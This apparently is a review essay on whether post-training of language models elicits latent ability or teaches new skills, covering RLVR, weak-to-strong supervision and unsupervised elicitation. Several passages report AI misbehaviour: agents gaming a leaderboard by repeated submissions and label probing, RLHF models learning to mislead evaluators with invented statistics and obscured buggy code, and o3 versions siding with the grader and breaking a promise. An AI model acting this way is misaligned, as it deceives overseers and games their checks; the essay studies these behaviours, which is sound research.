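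| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH-500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

On MATH-500, power sampling recovered 87% of the Qwen model's gain from RLVR, and low temperature alone recovered two thirds. Much of the gain here seems to come from avoiding unlikely mistakes, as in the chess experiments. The Phi results are less informative, because RLVR hardly helped that model in mathematics and made it much worse at programming. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a method that is 7 to 40 times faster than the original power sampling and does at least as well in 13 of 16 combinations of model and test.

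Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested Qwen3-4B-Base on a harder set of 120 AIME problems. RLVR training raised its pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%, but power sampling gave the base model no consistent gain over taking the likeliest token each time. Long answers may be part of the reason, since nearly twice as many responses ended without a final answer under power sampling as under ordinary sampling.

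The researchers then had the base model write the answers, but wherever the two models' top choices of token differed, they used the trained model's choice. They replaced about 4% of tokens this way, which raised pass@1 to 18.4%, nine tenths of the gain from training. Just making the base model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, raised it to 13.2%. The model can hardly learn any mathematics from that word, so about a third of the gain looks like elicitation.

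The rest is harder to classify. These answers averaged about 6,200 tokens, so 4% is about 250 tokens per answer, enough to give the base model a lot of guidance. When the researchers used the base model's own top choice at the points of disagreement, the score was only 14.7%. The base model could carry out most of each solution but needed help with certain decisions. We can't tell from this experiment whether the trained model had learned to make those decisions or had only become more willing to make them.

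### Gains from random rewards

Some surprising evidence for elicitation comes from training with rewards that don't favor correct answers. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and assigned the rewards at random. Its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when correct answers were rewarded. Rewarding wrong answers raised it by about 24 points. Random rewards carry no information about which answers are correct, so the improvement must have come from something already in the model.

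Random rewards should cancel out on average, but GRPO limits how far a token's probability can move in one round of updates. Suppose the limit is 20% in either direction. A token with a probability of 90% can rise to 100% without reaching its upper limit of 108%, but it reaches its lower limit at 72%. The limits therefore restrict decreases more than increases for high-probability tokens, so habits that were already strong get stronger. The later conference version of *Spurious Rewards* gives this clipping effect as the explanation. Qwen's habit was reasoning in program code, which tends to go with correct answers. According to Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, training with uninformative rewards raised the share of answers in this style from about 65% to over 90%.

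Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse under random rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, reports that Qwen's gains largely vanished on AIME 2025 and describes two alternatives to the clipping explanation. One is that the model had already seen the test problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest of 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from their first 60%, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The other is that the gains depend on the strength of the starting model. The evidence offered for this is that the clipping effect is too small to matter and that some models outside the Qwen family also improve.

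The starting score may also have understated the model's ability. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that Qwen's mathematics models are very sensitive to the format of the prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that anyone who says reinforcement learning improves reasoning should at least show that it beats a prompt with a few worked examples, which requires no training. If part of the gain only makes up for a badly measured baseline, that part is still elicitation, but of a less interesting kind.

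*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses the effect to measure how well a model can perform after training on random rewards, without any feedback about correctness. In one experiment, an OLMo model trained on prompts made of random tokens, and the outcome depended sharply on whether the prompts also included an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. So the prompt itself can bring out behaviour that random updates then reinforce.

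I put little weight on MATH-500 results from Qwen2.5 models, including some of Karan and Du's best. Yue and colleagues' conclusions are less vulnerable to this problem because they also tested a Llama model and used programming problems from as late as January 2025.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Pass@k counts an answer as correct regardless of how the model reached it. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts. A base model's high score at large k might therefore include many lucky guesses.

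Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, proposed a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which requires valid written reasoning as well as a correct answer. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by RLVR and had another language model check the reasoning several times. The base model caught up as before under ordinary pass@k, but the trained model stayed ahead under the stricter measure on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, up to 1,024 attempts. The AIME 2025 result is more convincing because those problems appeared after the base model's training data ended.

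A reward for the final answer can improve reasoning that nobody checks. Suppose valid reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time and flawed reasoning 10% of the time, and a fifth of the model's answers contain valid reasoning. The average reward is then 0.26. If an answer's advantage is its reward minus this average, divided by the standard deviation of the rewards, answers with valid reasoning have an average advantage of about 1.46 and the others about −0.36, so training makes valid reasoning more common. This explanation fails if the model has a flawed method that reliably gives the right answer.

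The objection doesn't overturn the earlier findings. Yue and colleagues anticipated it and read the base models' reasoning on the hardest problems those models solved. They found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems on GSM8K and five of six on AIME 2024. The samples are small, but lucky guesses can't explain the programming results either, because code rarely passes a full set of tests by accident. On MATH-500 and another of Wen and colleagues' tests, the base model produced valid solutions within a few attempts, and RLVR added little. The trained model's lead under the stricter measure therefore seems limited to hard problems.

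### Longer training and new combinations

RLVR might also need more training time. In 2025, Liu and colleagues argued in *ProRL* that prolonged reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve. According to Wen and colleagues, *ProRL* found new patterns of reasoning after long training but acknowledged some loss in pass@k. Liu and colleagues suspected that earlier experiments had covered only one subject, such as mathematics, and had stopped before the model had really begun to explore. Yue and colleagues' own run is evidence against this argument, since its pass@256 kept falling as training went on, but it also covered only one subject.

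Cleaner evidence for new ability comes from invented tasks, where researchers know what the model has seen. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught a model functions that transform strings of text. Once the model knew two functions separately, reinforcement learning could teach it to apply one to the result of the other, a combination it had not seen. The model also solved problems that chained together more functions than any in training. It could combine skills in a different task too, if it already knew each skill that task needed. Ordinary next-token training on the same data had none of these effects.

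In a blog post about the work, Yuan and colleagues add that the reinforcement learning had to include combined problems, because practice on single functions did not teach the model to combine them. They also think the negative pass@k results hold only for tasks where the base model already does well.

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, got a different result with arithmetic in a made-up number system. Their model learned to solve longer chains of problems only if its earlier fine-tuning had included some two-part chains. Without these, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the model had the separate skills.

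*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) offers a likely reason for the disagreement. Qu fine-tuned small models to perform two operations on five-digit strings: moving the first digit to the end, and adding three to the first digit. Each test problem required a sequence of two to four operations, including both kinds. These are the results for Qwen3-1.7B before and after the same reinforcement learning.

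| Fine-tuning beforehand | pass@1 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| First operation only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Both operations separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Both, plus 100 combined examples | 6.4% → 45.2% | 18.0% → 48.2% |
| Both, plus 300 combined examples | 75.1% → 98.8% | 89.3% → 100% |

The model in the second row could perform either operation perfectly, but it never produced a complete solution, so it never received a reward. With 100 examples, which were enough to produce some successes, training raised both pass@1 and pass@64. With 300 examples, most of the remaining gain was in pass@1, as in Yue and colleagues' experiments.

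Gemma-3-1B seemed to be an exception. It also knew both operations and solved none of the test problems in 64 attempts, yet reinforcement learning raised its pass@1 to 48% on average. According to the training records, it had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each. Those few successes among 128,000 answers were apparently enough for reinforcement learning to work, though the ability would have looked entirely new to anyone who saw only the test results.

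### Controlling what pre-training contained

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, tried to reconcile the two sides by pre-training their own base models, with 100 million parameters, on artificial word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They then applied reinforcement learning at different levels of difficulty and measured pass@128. They counted an answer only if every step was right, which excluded lucky guesses.

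On problems like those in pre-training, reinforcement learning improved pass@1 but never pass@128, because the base model's pass@128 was already close to the maximum. On longer problems, pass@128 rose by up to 42 points when training used problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could sometimes solve. The gains disappeared when the training problems were too easy or much too hard. Zhang, Neubig and Yue conclude that studies of standard mathematics and coding tests found no new ability because pre-training had already covered those tasks well.

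They also varied how often the base model had seen a particular setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. When simple problems in that setting made up 0.1% of the pre-training data or less, reinforcement learning failed to extend the model's skills to it. At 1%, it succeeded even on problems with 20 operations.

Other controlled studies mostly agree that reinforcement learning can build new combinations of skills. In *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, a model learned to solve problems that its pre-trained version rarely solved even with far more attempts. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models on a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The models learned to build expressions with structures absent from training, though some lopsided structures remained difficult.

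Reinforcement learning has been less successful at teaching models new methods. In Krishnamurthy and colleagues' experiments, a model that knew two ways of solving problems learned to pick the right one for each type of problem, and its accuracy rose from 47% to 96%. A model that knew only one way never discovered the other and reached 58% at best. *OMEGA* (2025) reports a similar limit in mathematics. After reinforcement learning, models were much better at separate skills but combined them unreliably, and their accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that needed a new strategy.

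Across these results, the effect of reinforcement learning depends mainly on how often the base model succeeds before training. When it succeeds fairly often, training makes it more reliable but may narrow the range of problems it can solve. When it rarely succeeds but has the component skills, training can lead it to combine them in ways it almost never would have before. When it never succeeds, or lacks one of those skills, rewarding correct answers alone has no effect, and the model first needs examples.

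### Frontier models

The largest models in the main comparisons have about 32 billion parameters, and most of the controlled experiments used far smaller ones. The need for an occasional success should hold at any size because it follows from how the method works, but the finding that base models overtake their trained versions may not hold for larger models. *Composition-RL* (2026) shows at least that training on combined problems still helps as models get larger. A 30-billion-parameter model trained on pairs of linked problems scored 78% on chains of three, compared with 58% when trained on single problems. For a 4-billion-parameter model, the scores were 69% and 40%.

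Frontier developers can also train for longer and on more varied problems. Zhang, Neubig and Yue suggest repeatedly checking which problems a model can just about solve, since these change as it improves. Small gains could then add up. Suppose a solution needs four steps, and a base model gets each one right 1% of the time. It would solve the whole problem about once in 100 million attempts, so direct training would be hopeless. If training on easier problems first raises each step to 90%, and the model can combine the steps, it will solve the whole problem 66% of the time. Each stage only reinforces something the current model sometimes does, but the result is a skill the base model practically never showed, which makes the process closer to teaching than to elicitation.

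Outsiders can't easily tell whether this happens in frontier training. Even the mathematical results of 2026 that went beyond human experts don't settle it, because outsiders can't draw thousands of samples from the base models behind them.

### Who sets the target

In Karpathy's version of the average-persona view, a model can be only as skilled as the people who write its example answers, but RLVR doesn't require anyone to write them. People may still choose the problems and supply the final answers, but they can often do this without being able to solve the problems. For example, anyone with a computer can multiply two large primes, ask a model to factor the result and check its answer by multiplication.

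*Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* tests how much the demonstrators matter by first fine-tuning a small model on GSM8K solutions, with none, some or all of them deliberately corrupted. With correct solutions, the model solved 44% of the test problems in two attempts, and with only corrupted ones it solved 14%. After reinforcement learning with a correct answer key, both reached about 60%. Starting from eight short examples of wrong sums led to 69%, while reinforcement learning without any examples led to 35%. The model needed examples of the format, but the demonstrators' skill at arithmetic made almost no difference to the result. A model that settled near its demonstrators' level would have ended up far below 60%, although GSM8K is too easy to show that a model can surpass skilled people.

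In the invented example of experts and laypeople, a model trained to imitate the experts could never exceed 90% accuracy. With a checker, the experts' error rate no longer limits what the model can learn, because the checker rewards any correct answer, and only correct answers, whoever would have written them. Two thirds of the base model's correct answers in the example come from laypeople, and the checker rewards these too, including those that an ordinary writer would have reached only through a rare insight.

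A weaker form of the view could still be true, because reinforcement learning may only strengthen what a base model already does. It would then be limited by what the model absorbed from human writing, and Yue and colleagues' results on familiar tasks fit this. But that limit is the best the base model can do in hundreds of attempts, which is far from a typical person's performance. The argument also depends on having a reliable checker. For essays or medical advice, the reward usually has to come from people's ratings, so it again depends on the raters' judgement.

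## Strong models trained by weaker supervisors

When no program can check an answer, training relies on the judgement of a supervisor, who may know less than the model. On the average-persona view, the model should then settle near the supervisor's level, whereas on the elicitation view, even poor labels should bring out what the model can already do. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI found a way to measure which of these happens by using a weak model in place of the human supervisor.

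### A small model as the supervisor

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained three models for each task:

- The weak supervisor is a small base model that they fine-tuned on correct labels. It then labeled a new set of examples, with mistakes.
- The student is a large base model that they fine-tuned on the supervisor's labels.
- The ceiling model is a copy of the large model that they fine-tuned on correct labels. Its score estimates how well the large model can do the task.

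All the base models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest took roughly ten million times as much computation to pre-train as the smallest.

Their main measure is performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60, the student 72 and the ceiling model 80, the PGR is 12/20, or 0.6. The PGR is 0 if the student only matches its supervisor and 1 if it does as well as it would have with correct labels. The strong average-persona view therefore predicts a PGR near 0, and the elicitation view predicts one near 1.

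### Language tasks, chess and ratings

The researchers used three kinds of task. The first was a set of 22 language tests on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, which they turned into yes-or-no questions. The second was chess puzzles, where the model had to find the best first move. The third was reward modeling, or predicting which of two chatbot answers a human rater preferred. For this they used the data OpenAI had collected to train ChatGPT.

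| Task | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Language tests | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, and often above 0.5 for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, and sometimes above 0.4 when the two models were close in size |
| Reward modeling | Usually about 0.1, and almost never above 0.2 |

The strong models beat their weaker supervisors in nearly every combination, so a supervisor's skill is not a hard limit on the model it trains. But ordinary fine-tuning left much of the gap between the supervisors' performance and what the strong models could achieve. It did worst on reward modeling, the task closest to how developers post-train chatbots.

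A student can also beat its supervisor without any latent ability, by averaging out random errors as the chess models did. This may account for part of the result, but it doesn't easily explain why larger students recovered more of the gap on the language tests, since they learned from the same labels as smaller ones. The larger models had probably learned something in pre-training that helped them avoid repeating their supervisors' errors.

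A more important limitation of these results is that the weakest supervisors were about as capable as GPT-2, which is worse than a typical person at most of these tests, so even a student that answered like a typical person would beat them. Burns and colleagues raise a related concern they call pre-training leakage. Their students had read many human answers to similar questions, so good answers may have been unusually easy to bring out. The experiment is good evidence against Karpathy's claim that the labelers set the limit, but it leaves open whether human writing sets one.

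### Letting the student disagree

Ordinary fine-tuning penalizes the student whenever it departs from a label, including when the label is wrong. Burns and colleagues therefore added a confidence term, which rewards the student for being sure of its own answer. In simplified form:

loss = (1 − α) × penalty against the supervisor's label + α × penalty against the student's own top answer

Suppose the student gives "yes" a probability of 80% and the supervisor's label is "no". Ordinary training pushes that probability towards zero. If α is 0.75, the two penalties balance at 75%, so the student hardly changes its answer. When the supervisor also says "yes", both penalties push the probability towards 100%.

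With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this term raised the median PGR on the language tests from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. GPT-4 performed close to GPT-3.5, although its supervisor was only about as good as GPT-2. The student also copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. But the term strengthens whatever answer the student already favours, so it can help only if the student's own answers are often right. Small students did slightly worse with it.

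No method worked for all three tasks. In chess, the researchers used a chain of models, each labeling examples for a slightly larger one. This worked better than having the smallest model label examples for the largest directly, but it helped only a little on the language tests and not at all on reward modeling. For reward modeling, they first fine-tuned the student on the text of the chatbot answers, without any ratings, which raised PGR by 0.1 to 0.2.

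### Why the truth can be easier to learn than the errors

Measuring the student's prediction loss in bits helps explain both the successes and the failures. Suppose a supervisor labels 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly. The student might learn to give the true answer and treat the supervisor's mistakes as noise. It would then predict each label with 70% confidence, for an average loss of 0.88 bits per label. Or it might learn to copy the supervisor. If it can predict the supervisor's labels 95% of the time, its average loss is only 0.29 bits per label.

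Copying therefore saves about 0.6 bits per label. But a base model that already distinguishes true from false statements needs little training to apply the first rule, whereas a particular small model's pattern of mistakes is new to it. If that gives the first rule an initial advantage of 30 bits, the student will favour the truth for the first 50 labels and copying the supervisor after that. If the mistakes are too erratic for the student to predict, copying saves nothing and the student will continue to favour the truth.

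The experiments fit this account quite well. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. On the language tests, stopping when accuracy peaked would have raised PGR by 0.15, though finding the peak requires correct labels. Students did better when the supervisor's errors were harder to imitate. Larger students also copied fewer errors than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to copy them.

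Later theoretical papers mostly agree that training too much on the weak model's labels can be harmful. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits that depend on the weak model's quality, and recommends stopping before the strong model fits the labels too closely. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites large experiments in which adding more weak labels eventually removed the strong model's advantage, even when it was much more capable than the weak model. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) explains the advantage by arguing that weak supervision elicits features the strong model learned in pre-training. But its analysis assumes that the strong model already has those features, so it can't show whether real models do.

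Burns and colleagues looked for such features by using correct labels to train a simple classifier to read the answers from a model's internal state. The classifier was 72% accurate on the base model and 78% accurate on a student fine-tuned on weak labels. Fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels reached 82%. Training on flawed labels had thus made the right answers easier to find inside the network. The classifier was also clearly more accurate than the student's own answers, so part of what the student had gained didn't show in its output.

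### What is true and what a person would believe

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had described this problem two years earlier. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that protects a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and people judge which predicted video looks best. A plan that stops the thief and a plan that tampers with the camera could produce the same video. To predict the video correctly, the system must in some sense represent the tampering, so its developers would like to train it to answer "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

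The system could learn to answer in two ways. A direct translator puts the system's own information about the diamond into words, while a human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that answer. If people label only the cases they understand, both methods give the same answers, so training can't distinguish them. They differ when the thief has made the video misleading, which is when the answer matters most. If the labelers make any mistakes, the human simulator fits the labels better because it makes the same mistakes.

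A model that imitates the average data labeler, as Karpathy describes, is a human simulator. Proponents of the elicitation view hope that post-training can instead produce a direct translator, whose answers need not match those of any human writer.

This comparison suggests that experiments with small supervisors are too optimistic. Predicting its pre-training text rarely required GPT-4 to model the errors of a GPT-2-sized network, but often required it to model the errors of people, so human labelers' mistakes could be far easier to copy. In the example above, if the truth's head start falls from 30 bits to 3, the student switches to copying after about five labels. Burns and colleagues acknowledge this difference and expect imitation to be a bigger problem when people supervise models more capable than themselves.

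### Choosing which labels to trust

The 2023 figures are no longer the best achieved. One newer approach discards labels that are probably wrong. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict from the supervisor's internal state whether its answer was correct, and kept only the highest-rated answers. Training this network requires some correct labels, but they can come from a different set of questions in the same format.

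In one test on multiple-choice questions, the supervisor was a model with 1 billion parameters that scored 43.1%, and the student had 13 billion.

| Training of the student | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 73.8% |
| Randomly chosen weak labels | 74.7% |
| Filtered weak labels | 80.9% |
| Correct labels | 81.2% |

Across eight pairs of models, students trained on filtered labels did as well as those trained on correct labels in five cases, according to a statistical test, and better in one. The filter transferred poorly to tasks with a different answer format.

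PGR also has a weakness here, because it can be high either when the supervisor brought out a latent ability or just when the student was already strong before training. This student was so far ahead of the supervisor that its PGR was 0.81 before it had seen any labels, and training on random weak labels raised that only to 0.83. Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead measure improvement from the student's own starting score. By that measure, the random labels recovered 12% of the possible gain and the filtered ones 96%.

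Their mathematics results are harder to interpret. The supervisor solved only 4.3% of problems from the AIME competition. Reinforcement learning with its filtered answers to other problems raised an 8-billion-parameter student from 18.9% to 26.6% on AIME, close to the 27.4% it reached with correct answers. But the supervisor's unfiltered answers raised it almost as much, to 26.0%. The student was a Qwen model, and an older Qwen model improved at mathematics even with random rewards, so much of this gain may depend little on the supervisor.

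Another approach transfers only what the weak model learned in training. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) warns that a student that imitates a weaker model directly can lose general ability. It proposes comparing a weaker and a stronger small model, such as the same model before and after training, and applying the difference to the large model. If training made the small model three times as likely to take a certain step, the method makes the large model roughly three times as likely to take it too. *Allspark* (2026) describes several other methods from the same year that use this idea. These methods avoid the low ceiling that the average-persona view predicts for imitation, because the student learns from the difference between the two small models instead of copying finished answers.

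### AI agents that search for better methods

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings. The supervisor was a chat model with half a billion parameters, and the student was a base model with 4 billion. The task, predicting which of two chatbot answers people preferred, was much like the reward modeling task on which the original students had done badly.

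Two of the researchers had first spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. One of their methods, with a PGR of 0.78, estimated how likely the supervisor was to be wrong about each example, then used Bayes' rule to combine the supervisor's label with the base model's preference. Another, with a PGR of 0.93, rewarded the student for giving the same verdict when the order of the two answers was swapped. Both methods rely heavily on what the student can already do, in line with the elicitation view.

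The score of 0.97 may be too high because the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, and they used this to cheat. Some trained many copies of a model and kept the luckiest. Others changed their answer to one test question at a time and checked whether the score went up, which revealed the correct label.

Results on other tasks, which are a better test of the methods, were mixed. The agents' best method also worked on separate sets of mathematics and programming problems, while another worked on mathematics but failed on programming. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production data, the improvement was half a percentage point, which could be chance. They think they may not have got clear enough preferences from the base model. Until someone repeats the success at that scale, the safest conclusion is that weak supervision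 can recover nearly all of a small student's performance on some tasks.

### Labels without a supervisor

If the student already has the ability, the supervisor's labels may do more harm than good. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, left them out. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), has a base model label a set of examples by itself and then learn from its own labels. It looks for a set of labels with a high score on

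U = α × predictability − contradictions

To measure predictability, the algorithm hides each label in turn, has the base model estimate that label's probability from all the others, and adds up the logarithms of these probabilities. Labels are easy to predict from one another when they all follow a single concept, such as whether a calculation is correct. But marking everything "true" would also make the labels predictable. The second term prevents this by counting contradictions, such as two different answers to the same problem both labeled "true".

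There are far too many possible sets to try them all, so the algorithm builds one up gradually:

1. It gives random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. It picks another example and chooses the label that the base model finds most probable, given the labels so far.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, it tries the consistent combinations and keeps the one with the highest score.
4. It accepts the change if U has risen. If U has fallen, it sometimes accepts the change anyway, but less often when the fall is large and less often as the search goes on.
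5. It repeats steps 2 to 4, and may return to earlier examples and correct them.

Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 3 base models on the finished labels and compared them with models trained on other labels. The models judged solutions to GSM8K problems and answers to TruthfulQA questions, and chose the more helpful and harmless of two replies from the Alpaca dataset.

| Task | ICM's labels | Correct labels | Human labels | GPT-4o's labels |
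|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.0% | 78.1% | – | 75.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 90.9% | 92.0% | – | 81.9% |
| Alpaca | 68.0% | – | 65.5% | 65.2% |

These results surprised the researchers so much that they repeated the experiment with an unlabeled copy of the data, to make sure the correct labels hadn't leaked in. One of them also reproduced the findings with separate code and a different model.

Nobody told the models which answers were right, so this training can hardly have taught them arithmetic or facts. Their improvement is strong evidence that the base models could already make these judgements, although without labeled examples they often did no better than guessing, even with a carefully optimized prompt. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why such methods work. A coherent set of labels is one that can be described in few bits using the base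 model, so choosing it amounts to choosing the simplest account of the data, as measured by that model.

Another test by Wen and colleagues supports this. They made sets of labels with as many errors as ICM's but placed the errors at random, and base models prompted with these labels did worse than those prompted with ICM's. ICM's errors presumably did less damage because they matched how the base model already interpreted the task, so it would have made many of them anyway.

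### A task where the model beats people

In another test, the model read two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and had to say which was more likely to be the man's. People find this hard, and five human annotators were right 60% of the time. The model reached about 80% accuracy with ICM, the same as with correct labels. Neither human labels nor commercial post-training brought out this performance.

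This is one of the clearest cases for the elicitation view, because the model had the ability before any post-training, the ability exceeds that of the people who would normally supervise it, and their labels would have hidden it. It also fits Yudkowsky's argument about prediction. Bloggers never have to guess their own gender from their writing, but a model that can guess it will predict their next words a little better, so it can learn this skill even if no writer in the training data had it.

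The skill is narrow, though, and probably relies on many weak statistical cues in word choice. Five annotators are also too few to show how well a trained specialist could do.

Wen and colleagues used the same approach to train a whole assistant. They had the base version of Claude Sonnet 4 label 5,000 comparisons between answers, trained a reward model on those labels, and then used it to train the assistant by reinforcement learning. On average, this assistant scored as well as one whose reward model was trained on Anthropic's human labels, with higher scores on chat and safety but lower scores on mathematics and code. The scores came from another reward model, from Claude Opus 4, so they measure how highly that model rated the answers.

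### When the model finds a different concept

ICM relies on the base model's understanding of the task, so it can find only concepts that are already prominent in that model. To demonstrate this, Wen and colleagues invented a person who prefers any poem that contains the word "sun". When ICM labeled which of two poems was better, its accuracy was no higher than chance. The model could surely have detected the word, and a handful of human labels would have shown that "better" meant containing it, but nothing in the task suggested this.

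A model that finds a plausible but wrong concept is more worrying, because its labels will look coherent. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this on related methods, including one that needs less compute than ICM and labels examples about as accurately. They took pairs of solutions to mathematics problems and added a character who agreed with one of the two, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. They also used the methods to label political statements as factually correct or incorrect, and nearly every method's labels matched the statements' political leaning better than their truth.

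The methods' verdicts were also about as confident on political opinions, which have no correct answer, as on mathematics. Canavan and colleagues think earlier tests were too favourable because truth was usually the most prominent concept in the data. They didn't test fine-tuning or weak-to-strong training, which might work better. But people would want to use such methods mainly on questions they can't answer themselves, where they have no correct labels to check whether the model has picked out the wrong concept.

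Even when a model has the right ability, eliciting it therefore requires something to identify it. Human labels do this imperfectly, and they also contain the labelers' errors.

### Training for approval

Most post-training on open-ended tasks uses people's ratings of finished answers, which should allow a model to write better answers than its raters could. But the training rewards answers that raters approve of, which can be wrong.

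*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by some of the researchers behind ICM, tested this by training 7-billion-parameter models on two tasks. In the first, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Its reward came from a network trained to predict human ratings, either of such arguments or of chatbot answers in general. In the second, the model wrote programs, and the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests for each problem. The researchers chose this reward because human evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

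People then judged the answers from before and after training. They had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgments. The two columns on the right show how often they accepted a wrong answer as correct.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Accepted when wrong, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
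| Reading, general ratings | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy hardly improved, but they became better at defending wrong answers with invented statistics, selective quotations and more consistent arguments. Their programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the obvious bugs that evaluators looked for first. Incorrect programs could now pass every test an evaluator wrote, even though the model had never seen those tests. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the new programs than on the old ones, so lack of effort doesn't explain their mistakes.

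Neither view predicts this result. Imitating a typical rater should not have made the model more persuasive without also making it more accurate, and if raters only had to bring out ability the model already had, it should have improved at the task. In a control experiment that based the reward on the correct answers, accuracy did improve, and the model's remaining errors misled people far less often. The model could therefore get better at the task, whether by elicitation or by learning something new, but it could gain approval more easily in other ways.

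The time limits made the evaluators easier to fool, and experts with more time would presumably have caught more errors. The study also used small models. More capable ones could make better use of good feedback, but they could also write more convincing wrong answers.

### Siding with the grader

One model may work out what its grader wants and aim for it, while another only happens to produce what the grader likes. If both behave well in training, their scores won't distinguish them, much as the direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers to easy questions. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to distinguish them by changing what the model believes the grader wants.

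Researchers fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents saying, for example, that the automatic grader rewards one coding style and users prefer another. They trained a second copy on documents that said the reverse. If the model follows the grader, each copy should write code in the style its documents say the grader rewards. The documents described what each party wanted but never how AI systems behave, so the copies had no example to imitate. The researchers first tested the method on models they had trained to please a particular party, and it usually identified that party.

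They then applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more strongly than earlier ones, whether the other party was users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. Which side the models took in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed much less.

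The largest effect was on honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then finds it can't finish the task without the tool. The documents said either that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewards finishing | When the grader rewards honesty |
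|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version could be more honest than the early one or much less honest, depending on what it had learned about the grader. Højmark and colleagues considered other explanations, such as later versions absorbing the documents better, and concluded that none accounts for the trend. The increase was weaker and less certain on two of their four main coding tests. The released o3 also went through safety training that these versions lacked.

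This is the human simulator's problem with a grader in place of the human. These versions of o3 increasingly chose their behaviour by what would score well, whereas under the average-persona view, post-training makes a model resemble the people who supervise it. Choosing behaviour this way doesn't limit a model's skill, but it means that even a model with expert ability may withhold a correct answer if it has learned that its grader prefers a different one.

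## AI results beyond human experts in 2026

Open problems in mathematics can test whether the best human answer limits a model, because a model that solves one can't be copying anyone's solution. Most of the experiments described so far couldn't test this, because they used problems that some person could already solve. Between May and November 2026, AI systems solved many open problems, including the most famous.

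### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Under the hypothesis, every zero outside a well-understood set has a real part of exactly 1/2. In October 2026, OpenAI released a model's proof that no zero has a real part above 7/8. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) explains that the number of primes below x therefore differs from its predicted value by at most about x^(7/8). The full hypothesis would lower this limit to about x^(1/2). For x = 10^24, that would reduce the largest possible error from about 10^21 to about 10^12.

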